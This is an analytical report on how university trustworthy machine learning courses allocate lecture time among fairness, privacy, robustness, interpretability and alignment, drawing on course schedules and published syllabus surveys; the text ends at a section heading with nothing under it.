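# How trustworthy machine learning courses divide their lecture time among fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and alignment

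## What these courses teach and how their lecture time can be counted

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A program that is accurate on average can still turn down loan applicants from one group more often than equally reliable applicants from another, or reveal parts of the records it learned from. Many universities teach such problems and their remedies in a one-term course for graduate students and advanced undergraduates, usually titled "Trustworthy Machine Learning".

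A combined course here means a university course that teaches at least three of these five subjects: fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and alignment. Combined courses differ in which subjects they include. Stanford University's *cs329T* (2022) covered explanations, fairness, privacy and robustness, with no mention of alignment. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) had five areas: privacy, robustness, fairness, "attack surfaces" and the alignment of large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. The catalogue entry for the University of Maryland's *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) lists robustness, uncertainty, fairness, transparency, values alignment and AI safety, followed by "etc." None of the three descriptions includes all five subjects. Because a term is short, an instructor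 who adds a subject usually has to take the time from something else.

### The subjects

Fairness is the study of whether a model treats people or groups unjustly differently. It includes formal criteria for judging this and methods for meeting them. The University of Illinois Chicago's *CS 516* (2025), a course on responsible data science, spent two consecutive classes on definitions of fairness and impossibility theorems, which prove that certain reasonable definitions cannot all hold at once. For example, suppose a court uses a risk score on two groups of 1,000 people, one with 500 future reoffenders and the other with 200. In both groups, the score flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, but only 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5%. If the groups reoffend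 at different rates, any score that raises false alarms and is equal across the groups on the first two measures must be unequal on the third. The usual real example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, which *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) found to be a common example of bias in AI ethics syllabi.

The subject of privacy covers what a model reveals about its training data or its users, and how to limit that. A typical lecture teaches differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private at level ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that limit is about 1.1, so someone who studies the finished model learns very little about whether a given person was in the data. In a 2025 course, Fioretto assigned readings on how to program such procedures and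 how to audit them, since the privacy an implementation provides can differ from the privacy its designers prove.

Robustness is whether a model keeps working when its inputs change. Adversarial robustness concerns changes made by an attacker. A lecture might show how to calculate which way to nudge each pixel in a photograph so that the model misclassifies it while a person sees no difference. Inputs can also change without an attacker, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data (distribution shift). For example, a model trained on one hospital's patients may be used at another hospital where the patients are older (covariate shift) or where the same disease occurs at a different frequency (label shift).

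Interpretability, which many instructors call explainability, covers methods for understanding why a model gives an output. *IST 597* (2026), another trustworthy machine learning course, has two classes on it, with readings on the methods LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records the effect on the output, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The weights show which features mattered for that decision. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Each feature's credit is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

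Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and it is the hardest of the five topics to define. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the literature has many definitions, some of them incompatible. Scientists largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so much research uses a less demanding definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A lecture on alignment can therefore be about a training method. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI (2022) described when it announced its chatbot ChatGPT. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained a model on them. People then ranked several of the model's answers by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second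 program that scores answers roughly as those people would, and trained the chatbot further to earn high scores. Instructors also use "alignment" for lectures on whether people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves, which have little in common with lectures on RLHF, so a count has to record which of the two a course teaches.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. Some of the ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues examined covered it through the public disagreement between Elon Musk, who wanted AI regulated before any disaster, and Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Musk's fears were themselves harmful.

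Several combined courses also teach uncertainty, which is not one of the five topics but can take up a lot of lecture time. These lectures cover whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

### Two claims and a dividing line

Two claims can be tested against the schedules of these courses. The first is that courses before 2023 gave alignment and catastrophic risk at most one lecture, and the second is that later courses made room for language models by cutting lecture time on fairness.

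The claim about fairness is the harder to test because it is about displacement, in which one subject loses lectures in a course while another gains them. Only a comparison of two or more offerings of the same course can show this. If a group of courses from 2025 spends less lecture time on fairness than a different group from 2021, the reason may simply be that different people teach them. A subject that disappears from a combined course may also have moved to another course at the same university, which is a much smaller loss for students who take both.

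Both claims depend on the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI released it as a research preview, with modest expectations. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which some employees bet on how many users it would have after a week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million within five days.

Research changed quickly afterwards. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences by keyword. Papers on language models numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences grew much more slowly, so the share of accepted papers that were on language models rose from under 4% in 2022 to 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025. Teaching could change just as quickly. Kira's *Reinforcement Learning Part 3*, a spring 2023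 lecture for a general deep-learning course at Georgia Tech, already listed "RL from Human Feedback for ChatGPT" among the day's topics.

Research on language models was growing quickly before ChatGPT. For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched 77 computer science conferences and had a language model judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was about large language models. They found 503 papers in 2019 and 2,027 in 2022, a fourfold rise that ChatGPT could have had little to do with, then 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. Training from human feedback also predates ChatGPT, since OpenAI cites a 2020 paper on using it to teach models to summarize. An instructor planning a course in 2021 therefore had material on both language models and alignment available. If schedules from that time omit it, a lack of material does not fully explain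 why.

A course that ran in autumn 2022 had given most of its lectures by November 30, when ChatGPT was released, so its schedule safely counts as pre-ChatGPT. Spring 2023 courses are harder to classify, because some instructors will have settled their plans before seeing ChatGPT and others will have rewritten theirs over the winter.

### The counting rule

One way to count a course's lecture time is to take the published schedule and remove the classes that do not teach a subject, which are introductions, reviews, exams and project presentations. Each remaining class, or content lecture, counts toward one subject, such as privacy or robustness, or half toward each of two if it plainly covers both. A subject's share is the number of content lectures counted toward it, including halves, divided by the total number of content lectures in that offering of the course. In symbols, if there are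 N content lectures and w(i,s) is the fraction of lecture i that belongs to subject s, the share of s is the sum of w(i,s) over all content lectures, divided by N. The fractions for each lecture add up to 1, so the shares of all the subjects add up to 100%.

A lecture also counts as a language-model lecture if it is about large language models, whichever property it teaches. This label comes from a second pass through the lectures and does not affect the shares.

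The University of British Columbia's *EECE 571J* (2025) includes a class titled "LLMs: Alignment and Jailbreaking Attacks". (Jailbreaking means crafting prompts to make a chatbot produce output its developer has tried to prevent.) Under the rule, the class counts as half a lecture on alignment and half a lecture on robustness. It also counts as one full language-model lecture.

The same schedule shows why one tag per lecture is not enough. Some of its entries are properties, such as "Privacy" and "Fairness, Ethics, Society". Others, such as "LLMs: Grounding and Factuality", begin with the kind of system studied. A lecture on what language models leak about their training data would fit equally well under "Privacy" or "LLMs", so anyone counting from a single list would have to choose between them.

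That choice can create a false trend. A course might have 12 lectures, three each on fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability, with none about language models. Two years later the instructor still gives three lectures on each topic, but one of the three now takes its examples from language models. On a single list with an entry for "LLMs", fairness drops from three lectures to two, or from 25% to 17%, and language models rise from zero to 33%. The course appears to have cut fairness to make room for language models, yet students hear as much about fairness as before. With two tags, fairness correctly stays at 25% and the language-model count rises from zero to four.

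A topic can also lose lecture time without changing a single list. Suppose the instructor next replaces the lecture on fairness in language models with one on jailbreaking. Fairness loses a third of its time, but the list stays the same because both lectures are under "LLMs".

Some instructors already give each class two labels. Fioretto, for example, gave each class a general topic and a more specific one. "Unlearning" (making a trained model forget particular data) has one class of its own and another labeled "LLMs: Targeted unlearning".

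Most syllabus studies count how many courses mention a topic, not how much lecture time it gets. Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026), for example, found in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* that 10 of the 18 courses with public topic lists included testing. This is a sound way to learn what a new field consists of, but it counts a course with one lecture on testing the same as a course with six. Judging whether one subject crowds out another requires knowing how much lecture time each gets.

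### A worked example

The University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) is a combined course with a detailed public schedule for spring 2026. It covers robustness, interpretability and alignment, which is just enough to meet the definition. Of the 28 dated classes on the schedule, 18 are content lectures. The other ten are the course overview, a review of machine-learning models, two further reviews, two midterm exams and four sessions of project presentations.

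| Topic | Lectures | Share | Property | Language-model lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 17% | Robustness | 0 |
| Jailbreaking | 1 | 6% | Robustness | 1 |
| Distribution shift | 2 | 11% | Robustness | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 4 | 22% | Uncertainty | 1 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 22% | Interpretability | 0 |
| Neurosymbolic learning | 1 | 6% | Other | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning background | 1 | 6% | Other | 0 |
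| RLHF | 1 | 6% | Alignment | 1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 1 | 6% | Alignment | 1 |
| Fairness | 0 | 0% | Fairness | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0% | Privacy | 0 |

The percentages come to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. Two entries need a gloss. Neurosymbolic learning joins neural networks to explicit logical rules. Direct preference optimization starts from the same kind of human comparisons as RLHF but does without the separate reward model, and adjusts the language model directly so that it favours the answers people preferred. (The schedule has "Direct Policy Optimization", which is almost certainly a slip.)

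Robustness gets the most time, with six of the 18 lectures (33%). Uncertainty and interpretability get 22% each, and alignment gets 11%. No lectures cover fairness or privacy, but the University of Pennsylvania teaches both in a separate course, *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2026).

Four of the 18 lectures (22%) are about language models, with one under robustness, one under uncertainty and two under alignment. If language models had a separate category, those subjects would lose all four lectures, and alignment would have none left. Deciding which lectures to tag as language-model lectures takes some judgement. Only the lectures on jailbreaking and uncertainty have "LLMs" in their titles, so counting by title alone would give two lectures, or 11%. RLHF can train other kinds of system, but generative AI is meant to be covered in every part of this course, and direct preference optimization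 is primarily a method for language models, so four is the better figure.

The alignment share is more fragile. Two lectures out of 18 make 11% only if both of the neighbouring cases stay out.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses jailbreaking as an example of a robustness failure, since the attacker is looking for inputs that break the system. Penn appears to classify it the same way, because its jailbreaking lecture comes right after the ones on adversarial attacks and before the ones on distribution shift. But the lecture could also count as alignment, whose working definition is that a system behaves as intended, because a jailbroken chatbot explains how to do something its developer has forbidden. The University of British Columbia covers jailbreaking and alignment in one class. Counting Penn's lecture as alignment instead of robustness would raise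 alignment to three of 18 lectures, or 17%, and lower robustness from 33% to 28%.

The background lecture on reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because it comes immediately before RLHF and is presumably there mainly to make RLHF intelligible. Counting it as alignment also gives 17%, and counting both it and jailbreaking gives 22%, twice the original figure. Excluding it as an introduction would leave alignment with two lectures of 17, or 12%. It is better to keep it as a content lecture under "other", since reinforcement learning is a subject in its own right and the course's prerequisites are in machine learning generally, so the lecture is new material for many students. Jailbreaking can stay under robustness. If every schedule is treated this way, the narrow figure is comparable across courses, and the wide figure shows how large a share a critic could assign to alignment.

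Both alignment lectures are about training methods. No lecture title on the schedule mentions catastrophic risk or the wider problem of controlling very capable systems. If Penn had taught this same course in 2021, it would have contradicted the "one lecture or none" claim for alignment but fit it for catastrophic risk, which is a reason to count the two topics separately.

### What the count leaves out

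Penn calls the schedule tentative, so the instructors may have departed from it. It also contains small errors. The lecture numbers jump from 2 to 5 and later repeat 27 and 28, and one class at the end of March has a date in April. Counting the schedule's entries is therefore more reliable than using its lecture numbers.

Lecture titles show only part of what a course covers. In its course description, the University of Pennsylvania asks how to make sure that a system decides "in a fair and ethical manner", but fairness is not among the four topics listed next. It may come up in lectures on other topics, or the sentence may be left over from an earlier version. According to the description, each part of the course will also cover how its techniques apply to generative AI, so the 22% figure for language models is a minimum. Garrett and colleagues had the same difficulty with ethics syllabi,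 where facial recognition might come up in a class on privacy, bias or law. They warned readers not to take their percentages as a strong signal of relative importance, and added that a topic missing from a syllabus may still be part of the class.

This limit affects the claim about the years before 2023 more than the claim about changes within one course. Unlisted material can only add to the time spent on alignment, so counting by title tends to make the first claim look truer than it is. Within one course, an instructor who keeps the same style of title leaves out roughly the same things each year.

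The lecture shares leave out reading lists because the University of Pennsylvania's list does not match its lectures. Nine of the course's 43 readings (21%) are about fairness, which has no lecture, and none is about RLHF or direct preference optimization, which have one lecture each. Counting the readings would have made the course appear to cover a lot of fairness and no alignment. The mismatch arose because Penn reused the list from the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 7000* (2024), an earlier offering.

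The count also excludes homework and projects, which are a substantial part of a course. At Penn, homework is 30% of the grade and the final project another 30%. A student could spend a month on a fairness project, and that time would not be counted.

One lecture is also a larger share of some courses than of others. Penn meets twice a week for 90 minutes, and one lecture is 5.6% of its content. The University of British Columbia meets once a week and has seven content classes with a set subject up to late March, so one class is about 14% of the teaching on those subjects. Because "one lecture or none" can mean such different shares, it helps to give the share next to the number. A change of five or six percentage points in a course like Penn's is a single lecture, which an instructor may have moved just to fit a guest speaker's schedule.

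Deciding what a lecture is about takes judgement, and people disagree. Geng and colleagues had three coders label 93 topics. The coders took three rounds, discussing their differences after each, to reach an agreement of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. One person tagging lectures alone has no such check, but showing the lectures along with the shares lets readers who would tag them differently recalculate the shares.

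The last difficulty is that many universities keep their course schedules behind a login. For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) searched online and asked for contributions at a conference, and collected 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. They attributed the small number to paywalls and restricted access. Garrett and colleagues thought their sample of standalone ethics courses probably over-represented instructors who were active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials. Courses with public pages are therefore not a random sample, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. Instructors who post everything may also be more likely to rewrite their courses every year, in which case public schedules would exaggerate how fast the teaching has changed. But old pages also stay online long after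 a course has moved behind a login, which would make the teaching seem to change more slowly than it did.

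## What published surveys of syllabi have found

No published survey appears to count lecture time by subject in combined courses, or to measure how much alignment universities teach. Existing surveys mostly cover courses on AI ethics, or ethics lessons inside other computing courses. Most of them put bias or fairness at or near the top. This finding is weak evidence about combined courses, partly because few of the surveys had a category for lectures on alignment.

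### Courses on AI ethics

Garrett and colleagues studied 51 American courses in two groups, the larger of which was 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 universities. Two researchers took the topics from each course's schedule, reading list or description, grouped them into categories, and settled disagreements by discussion. Bias, which included fairness and discrimination, appeared in 87% of these 31 courses, followed by automation and robots at 71% and law and policy at 55%. Privacy appeared as its own category in only 32%. The researchers left out any category they found in fewer than five syllabi, and neither robustness nor interpretability is among the eight they kept.

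The largest survey of ethics courses, *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022), used topic modelling to find categories in 166 syllabi from 105 universities around the world. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. People then name the groups. Javed and colleagues presented a summary in 2023 at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

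The program found ten groups. Five were administrative, with words like "grade" and "plagiarism". The researchers labeled the other five "media and society", "philosophy", "responsibility", "data security", and "applications". "Media and society" was the most common. None of the five is named for fairness, and "bias" is among the main words for "data security", along with "legal" and "law".

The lack of a fairness topic does not show that these courses neglected fairness. Every course in the collection was an ethics course, yet ethics did not emerge as a topic either, presumably because a word that occurs in nearly every syllabus does little to distinguish one group from another. The method could easily miss alignment too, so the lack of an alignment topic is weak evidence that the courses left it out.

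*Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) applied similar methods to 45 syllabi and found that the leading topics were data, bias, privacy and fairness. Syllabi from 2023 onwards covered different topics from earlier ones. But the paper compared two groups of syllabi, not successive offerings of the same courses, so the difference is not evidence that newer topics displaced older ones within a course.

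Andrews and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to score 24 syllabi from 0 to 3 on each of 20 criteria. The model scored them four times, in the roles of an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an outside evaluator. The criteria concern inclusive teaching and the quality of fairness education, for example whether the stated learning outcomes clearly connect to algorithmic fairness. Most of them have little to do with how a course divides its time.

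The researchers also used the model to identify themes. Of the 18 graduate courses, ten covered fairness, eight ethics, five transparency and four accountability. The researchers also list privacy, explainability and robustness, but give no counts for them. They don't list safety or alignment.

These counts need some caution. The model made simple counting errors and at one point reported more syllabi than the dataset contained, so the researchers checked its counts by hand. The paper still gives inconsistent figures for ethics as a theme in the undergraduate courses, first two of six and then, a few lines later, 50%. The prompt also listed "equity, fairness, ethics" among its examples of themes, which may have steered the model towards them. The researchers had searched for syllabi with phrases such as "ML fairness course syllabus". Given that prompt and those search phrases, it is surprising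 that fairness appeared in only ten of the 18 syllabi.

The agreement between these surveys is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their samples overlap. Casey Fiesler, one of Garrett's co-authors, started a public spreadsheet where instructors could add their technology ethics courses. Garrett and colleagues took their standalone courses from it, Javed and colleagues took 123 of their 166 courses, and Hooper and Lunn took a few.

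### Ethics lessons inside technical courses

The second group in the survey by Garrett and colleagues is closer to trustworthy machine learning courses. It consists of 20 technical courses on AI and machine learning, taught at 12 universities, that all mentioned some ethics topic. Only 12% of technical courses in the earlier study that supplied them did so, even though the researchers were generous about what qualified. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics in the 20 courses. Most of these courses left ethics to the last two classes, and one listed it as a topic to discuss "if time allows".

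The biggest survey of this kind, *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025), collected 3,395 computing syllabi from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions. Fewer than half of these institutions had detailed course information on their websites. Two researchers read the syllabi for ethical content, including content that the instructor had not labelled as ethics, and found it in 75 courses, or 2.21%.

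That percentage is low partly because the 3,395 courses come from computer science and related fields generally, and a course on operating systems, for example, wouldn't be expected to discuss the ethics of AI. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), a similar survey restricted to 955 AI-related syllabi at top American universities, found ethics in 83 of them, or 8.7%. The common themes in those 83 were algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

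Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42% of the 75 Indian courses, accountability in 32%, algorithmic bias and fairness in 18%, and "AI safety and robustness" in 16%. Privacy's lead is partly due to the breadth of its category, in which Mittal and colleagues included regulation and international governance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fairness dominates ethics courses elsewhere as it does in America. One of the courses in which they found ethics content was titled "Trustworthy Machine Learning", but they give no separate results for it.

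### Whether the surveys had a category for alignment

A survey can show that a subject was absent only if the researchers had a category for it. The clearest example of such a category is "Beyond the Horizon", one of four that *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) used to sort the topics in 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025. It was for future possibilities such as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) and existential risk.

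| Survey | Courses | Leading subjects | Nearest category to alignment or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues, ethics courses | 31 | Bias (87%), automation and robots (71%) | "Future of AI" (26%) |
| Garrett and colleagues, technical courses | 20 | Bias, fairness, privacy | None reported |
| Javed and colleagues | 166 | Media and society | None |
| Hooper and Lunn | 45 | Data, bias, privacy, fairness | None reported |
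| Andrews and colleagues | 24 | Fairness, ethics | None reported |
| Mittal and colleagues | 75 | Privacy and law (42%), accountability (32%) | "AI safety and robustness" (16%) |
| Aljedaani and Parthasarathy | 83 | Bias, privacy, transparency, social impact | None among the main themes |
| Hooper | 24 | Present-day issues (127 of 285 coded topics) | "Beyond the Horizon" (9 of 285) |

No figure in the last column measures alignment. In the Indian survey, "AI safety and robustness" included attacks on models and secure behaviour, which count as robustness here, and safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while avoiding dangerous actions. A separate category for concerns specific to generative AI (11%) included "value misalignment" and misinformation.

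Garrett and colleagues similarly split catastrophic risk between two categories. They put superintelligence under "Future of AI", with the future of human jobs, and the existential threat from AI under philosophy and morality (45%), with the meaning of life. Readers therefore cannot tell from either category's percentage how many of the 31 courses discussed catastrophic risk.

Hooper's count is more useful, but it cannot be compared directly with the figure from Garrett and colleagues. Before ChatGPT, Garrett and colleagues found that 26% of courses covered the future of AI, whereas Hooper's nine topics are 3% of the 285 topics listed. Those nine could have come from nine different courses, which would be 38% of the 24, or from two or three courses with several each, so the share of courses could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The topics were a small part of what the later ethics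 courses listed, but this does not establish how much those courses covered alignment, since a lecture on RLHF is about a method in current use and would not belong in a category for hypothetical futures. One person also did most of the coding, which a second scholar reviewed, agreeing on at least 70%.

The missing categories matter because some ethics instructors were teaching alignment before ChatGPT. *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi*, a compilation of course goals and topic lists, includes a 2022 course by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright in which alignment is one of 11 weekly topics. A 2021 course at the University of Florida lists both "The Alignment Problem" and AI safety among its eight topics. Alignment is a listed topic in three of the eight courses that the compilation classes as philosophy-oriented and in none of the four it classes as data-science-oriented, although one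 of those four, a 2017 Cornell seminar, had readings on the benefits and risks of future AI. Twelve courses are too few to generalize from, but the split suggests that before 2023 a student was more likely to encounter the alignment problem in a philosophy department than in a technical course.

The nearest thing to a count of whole courses on alignment is an instructor's remark in *About This Course* (2024), the introduction to a winter 2024 alignment course. To the best of the instructor's knowledge, this was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course, and three of the other four courses were less than six months old. If that is right, there was only one such course before the middle of 2023. This fits the claim that universities taught little alignment before then, but it is one person's recollection and doesn't cover single lectures within broader courses.

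*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reviews AI safety courses, including ones at Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. These courses typically began with how models work, moved on to safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and had students design tests or analyse failures. The researchers call their selection "illustrative rather than exhaustive". They rated how much technical practice each course offered but did not count lectures. The only timetable they print is for their own seven-week course in Japan, which gave two full weeks and part of a third to alignment. Because they selected only courses about safety, their review cannot show how common such teaching is.

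### Presence and lecture time

As in most syllabus studies, the percentages above are mainly shares of courses that mention a topic, and ranking topics by lecture time could give a very different order. Suppose ten courses have 20 lectures each. All ten spend one lecture on fairness, and three of them spend ten lectures on robustness. Fairness would then appear in 100% of courses and robustness in 30%, but fairness would take up ten of the 200 lectures (5%) and robustness 30 (15%).

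The share of programs that a survey counts as covering a topic also depends on how little coverage is enough to qualify. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) found ethics in 29 of 36 American programs that teach AI for health care (81%). A program qualified if any of its public documents addressed ethics, responsible AI, fairness, bias, privacy or regulatory compliance, and the researchers did not grade depth. Only eight programs (22%) met a narrower criterion, teaching how health data come to exist or what limits the data place on a model. The researchers suspect that programs advertise more ethics than they teach, because marketing language tends to overstate socially valued topics. The usual worry about syllabi is the opposite, that they omit material the instructor covers in class.

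Two of the surveys come closer to measuring time. Mittal and colleagues recorded how many sessions each of 75 courses spent on ethics. Roughly 45 courses (60%) had one session, 15 (20%) had two, ten (13%) had a week (three to five sessions), and five (7%) were about AI ethics throughout. The first three groups therefore had between 105 and 125 ethics sessions in total. Assuming that a full course has 30 sessions, the other five courses had 150, more than half of the ethics sessions across all 75 courses. Aljedaani and Parthasarathy likewise found that most of their American courses had only one or two sessions on ethics.

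Both surveys report results for ethics as a whole, without dividing the sessions among fairness, privacy and the other topics. A course with a single session on privacy and bias would count in full toward both topics.

Javed and colleagues used a topic model to estimate each topic's share of the words in a syllabus. In computer science departments, responsibility had 23%, data security and applications 21% each, philosophy 19%, and media and society 16%. These shares can differ from shares of lecture time. If an instructor lists ten readings for one class and none for the next, the first will count for far more in the model, even though both classes take the same amount of lecture time.

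A survey that records only whether a topic appears on a syllabus cannot show whether fairness lost lecture time to language models. It could help slightly more in checking the claim that alignment had one lecture or none before 2023, because a survey with a category for alignment could identify the courses with none.

### How far the results apply to combined courses

Combined courses are technical, and security researchers often teach them. This probably changes which subjects come first, and the surveys provide some evidence that it does. Privacy ranked sixth of eight categories in the standalone ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues examined, but it was one of the top three topics in the technical courses. Differential privacy appeared in three of the 20 technical courses, while two of the 31 ethics courses had at least one lecture on it. These numbers are small, but they are consistent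 with technical courses giving privacy higher priority.

Course content also varies by department. Javed and colleagues estimated that media and society made up 31% of the content in humanities courses and 16% in computer science courses, while data security made up 13% in humanities and 21% in computer science. Humanities departments taught 62 of the 166 courses in their sample, so the overall ranking depends heavily on instructors who would be unlikely to teach a combined course. In Hooper's sample, 14 of the 24 courses were outside science and engineering.

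Researchers also tend to select courses for the subjects they then find. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) reports that all six courses studied in depth so far address harms such as bias and privacy risks. But a course could enter the dataset only if it dealt with societal impacts "such as bias, fairness, privacy, or governance", so this result does not show whether courses in general address those harms. The comparison of how the six courses treat them is still informative. Courses with more technical depth often explained the causes of a harm more clearly but covered governance less.

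Of the courses in these surveys, Carnegie Mellon University's *Trustworthy AI: Theory and Practice* comes closest to a combined course. Tan and colleagues list its topics as robustness to distribution shift, privacy and memorization, data poisoning (in which an attacker tampers with the training data) and jailbreaking, but not fairness. One short description is weak evidence, but together with the differences between departments it suggests that surveys of ethics courses overstate how much combined courses cover fairness and understate how much they cover robustness.

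The surveys of technical courses avoid some of this bias, but most of the courses they cover spend the term on another subject and add some ethics to it. An instructor with one session to spare may well choose bias or privacy as the topic because they are familiar and easy to introduce. The instructor of a combined course has a whole term for these subjects and must instead decide how many lectures to give each one.

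## Course schedules from before 2023

Nine combined courses from before 2023 have public records complete enough to count, and one has usable schedules for two years. Nine of these ten schedules have no lecture on alignment, and the tenth has one. No lecture title mentions catastrophic risk. The first claim therefore holds for these courses, although one instructor had planned to spend more time on safety.

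### The courses

The earliest schedule is for a seminar on trustworthy deep learning that UC Berkeley ran in spring 2019. A different researcher spoke almost every Monday. The topics included adversarial examples, causality, defences against fake news, information theory, and Pyro, a programming language for probabilistic models. Two talks were on explainability. The course description includes fairness, but no talk was about it.

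At the University of Wisconsin, Justin Hsu taught CS 763 in five blocks: differential privacy, adversarial machine learning, cryptography, fairness, and programming languages and verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified). Hsu's *Calendar (tentative)* for autumn 2019 lists a welcome session, four classes on differential privacy, and six in each of the other blocks. The *Calendar (tentative)* for autumn 2020 is nearly the same, with one more class on differential privacy and one fewer each on cryptography and verification.

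The University of Amsterdam's course began in 2019–20 because students on its master's program in AI asked for one on responsible AI. It is compulsory and takes about 150 students a year. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes its first two years. The course lasts four weeks, during which students take no other course. It has one general lecture on each of the four subjects in the title, one on reproducibility, and some guest lectures. Most of the work is a group project in which students rebuild a published algorithm and check whether they can reproduce its reported results, so the share of lectures on each subject is a poor guide to how they spent their time.

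In Stanford University's spring 2020 course, CS 335, seven of the 15 content lectures were on fairness, including separate ones on fairness in language processing and in computer vision. The original plan was eight of 16, but the instructors cancelled a class whose readings were all about fairness. The University of British Columbia course met once a week in early 2021 and had only six content classes with a stated subject.

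*CS 498* (Li, 2021), a spring course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had a long sequence of classes on attacks and defences. It covered attacks on a finished model, then poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model), and then how to defend against each. Three classes on privacy and one on fairness came near the end.

The last three schedules are from 2022. Liu's *Advanced Machine Learning* (2022) gives two schedules for a spring course at Johns Hopkins University, one planned and one headed "ACTUAL". The table uses the second. *Trustworthy Machine Learning (MATH80630)* (2022), an autumn course at HEC Montréal, a business school, had four weeks on fairness, three on privacy, one on robustness and three on interpretability. *Trustworthy AI*, taught at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz (JGU) from October 2022, lists fairness, interpretability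 and privacy as its three subjects.

| Course | Content lectures | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Interpretability | Alignment | Uncertainty and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, spring 2019 | 10 | 1.5 (15%) | 0.5 (5%) | 0 | 2 (20%) | 0 | 6 (60%) |
| Hsu, Wisconsin, autumn 2019 | 28 | 7 (25%) | 9 (32%) | 6 (21%) | 0.5 (2%) | 0 | 5.5 (20%) |
| Lucic and colleagues, Amsterdam, 2019–21 | 5 | 0 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 0 | 2 (40%) |
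| Stanford University, CS 335, spring 2020 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 7 (47%) | 5 (33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Hsu, Wisconsin, autumn 2020 | 27 | 7 (26%) | 9 (33%) | 6 (22%) | 0 | 0 | 5 (19%) |
| University of British Columbia, early 2021 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 0 | 1 (17%) |
| Li, Illinois, spring 2021 | 19 | 11.5 (61%) | 3 (16%) | 1 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 3.5 (18%) |
| Liu, Johns Hopkins, spring 2022 | 16 | 4 (25%) | 1 (6%) | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 1 (6%) | 6 (38%) |
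| MATH80630, HEC Montréal, autumn 2022 | 11 | 1 (9%) | 3 (27%) | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) | 0 | 0 |
| JGU, Mainz, from October 2022 | 8 | 0 | 1 (13%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) | 0 | 1 (13%) |
| All ten | 145 | 36 (25%) | 29.5 (20%) | 32 (22%) | 16.5 (11%) | 1 (1%) | 30 (21%) |

Some of these figures depend on judgement calls. The count leaves out guest lectures and other classes with no stated subject. Lectures on basic machine learning count as "other" unless the schedule labels them a review. Four of Wisconsin's 2019 cryptography classes count as privacy because they cover flaws that leak private data or ways to compute on data without revealing it. Moving them to "other" would cut privacy from nine lectures to five, or 18% of the total, and put robustness first. The Johns Hopkins row is the least exact because Liu listed topics by week, so a topic listed alone is assumed to have filled both of that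 week's classes.

### Which subjects dominated

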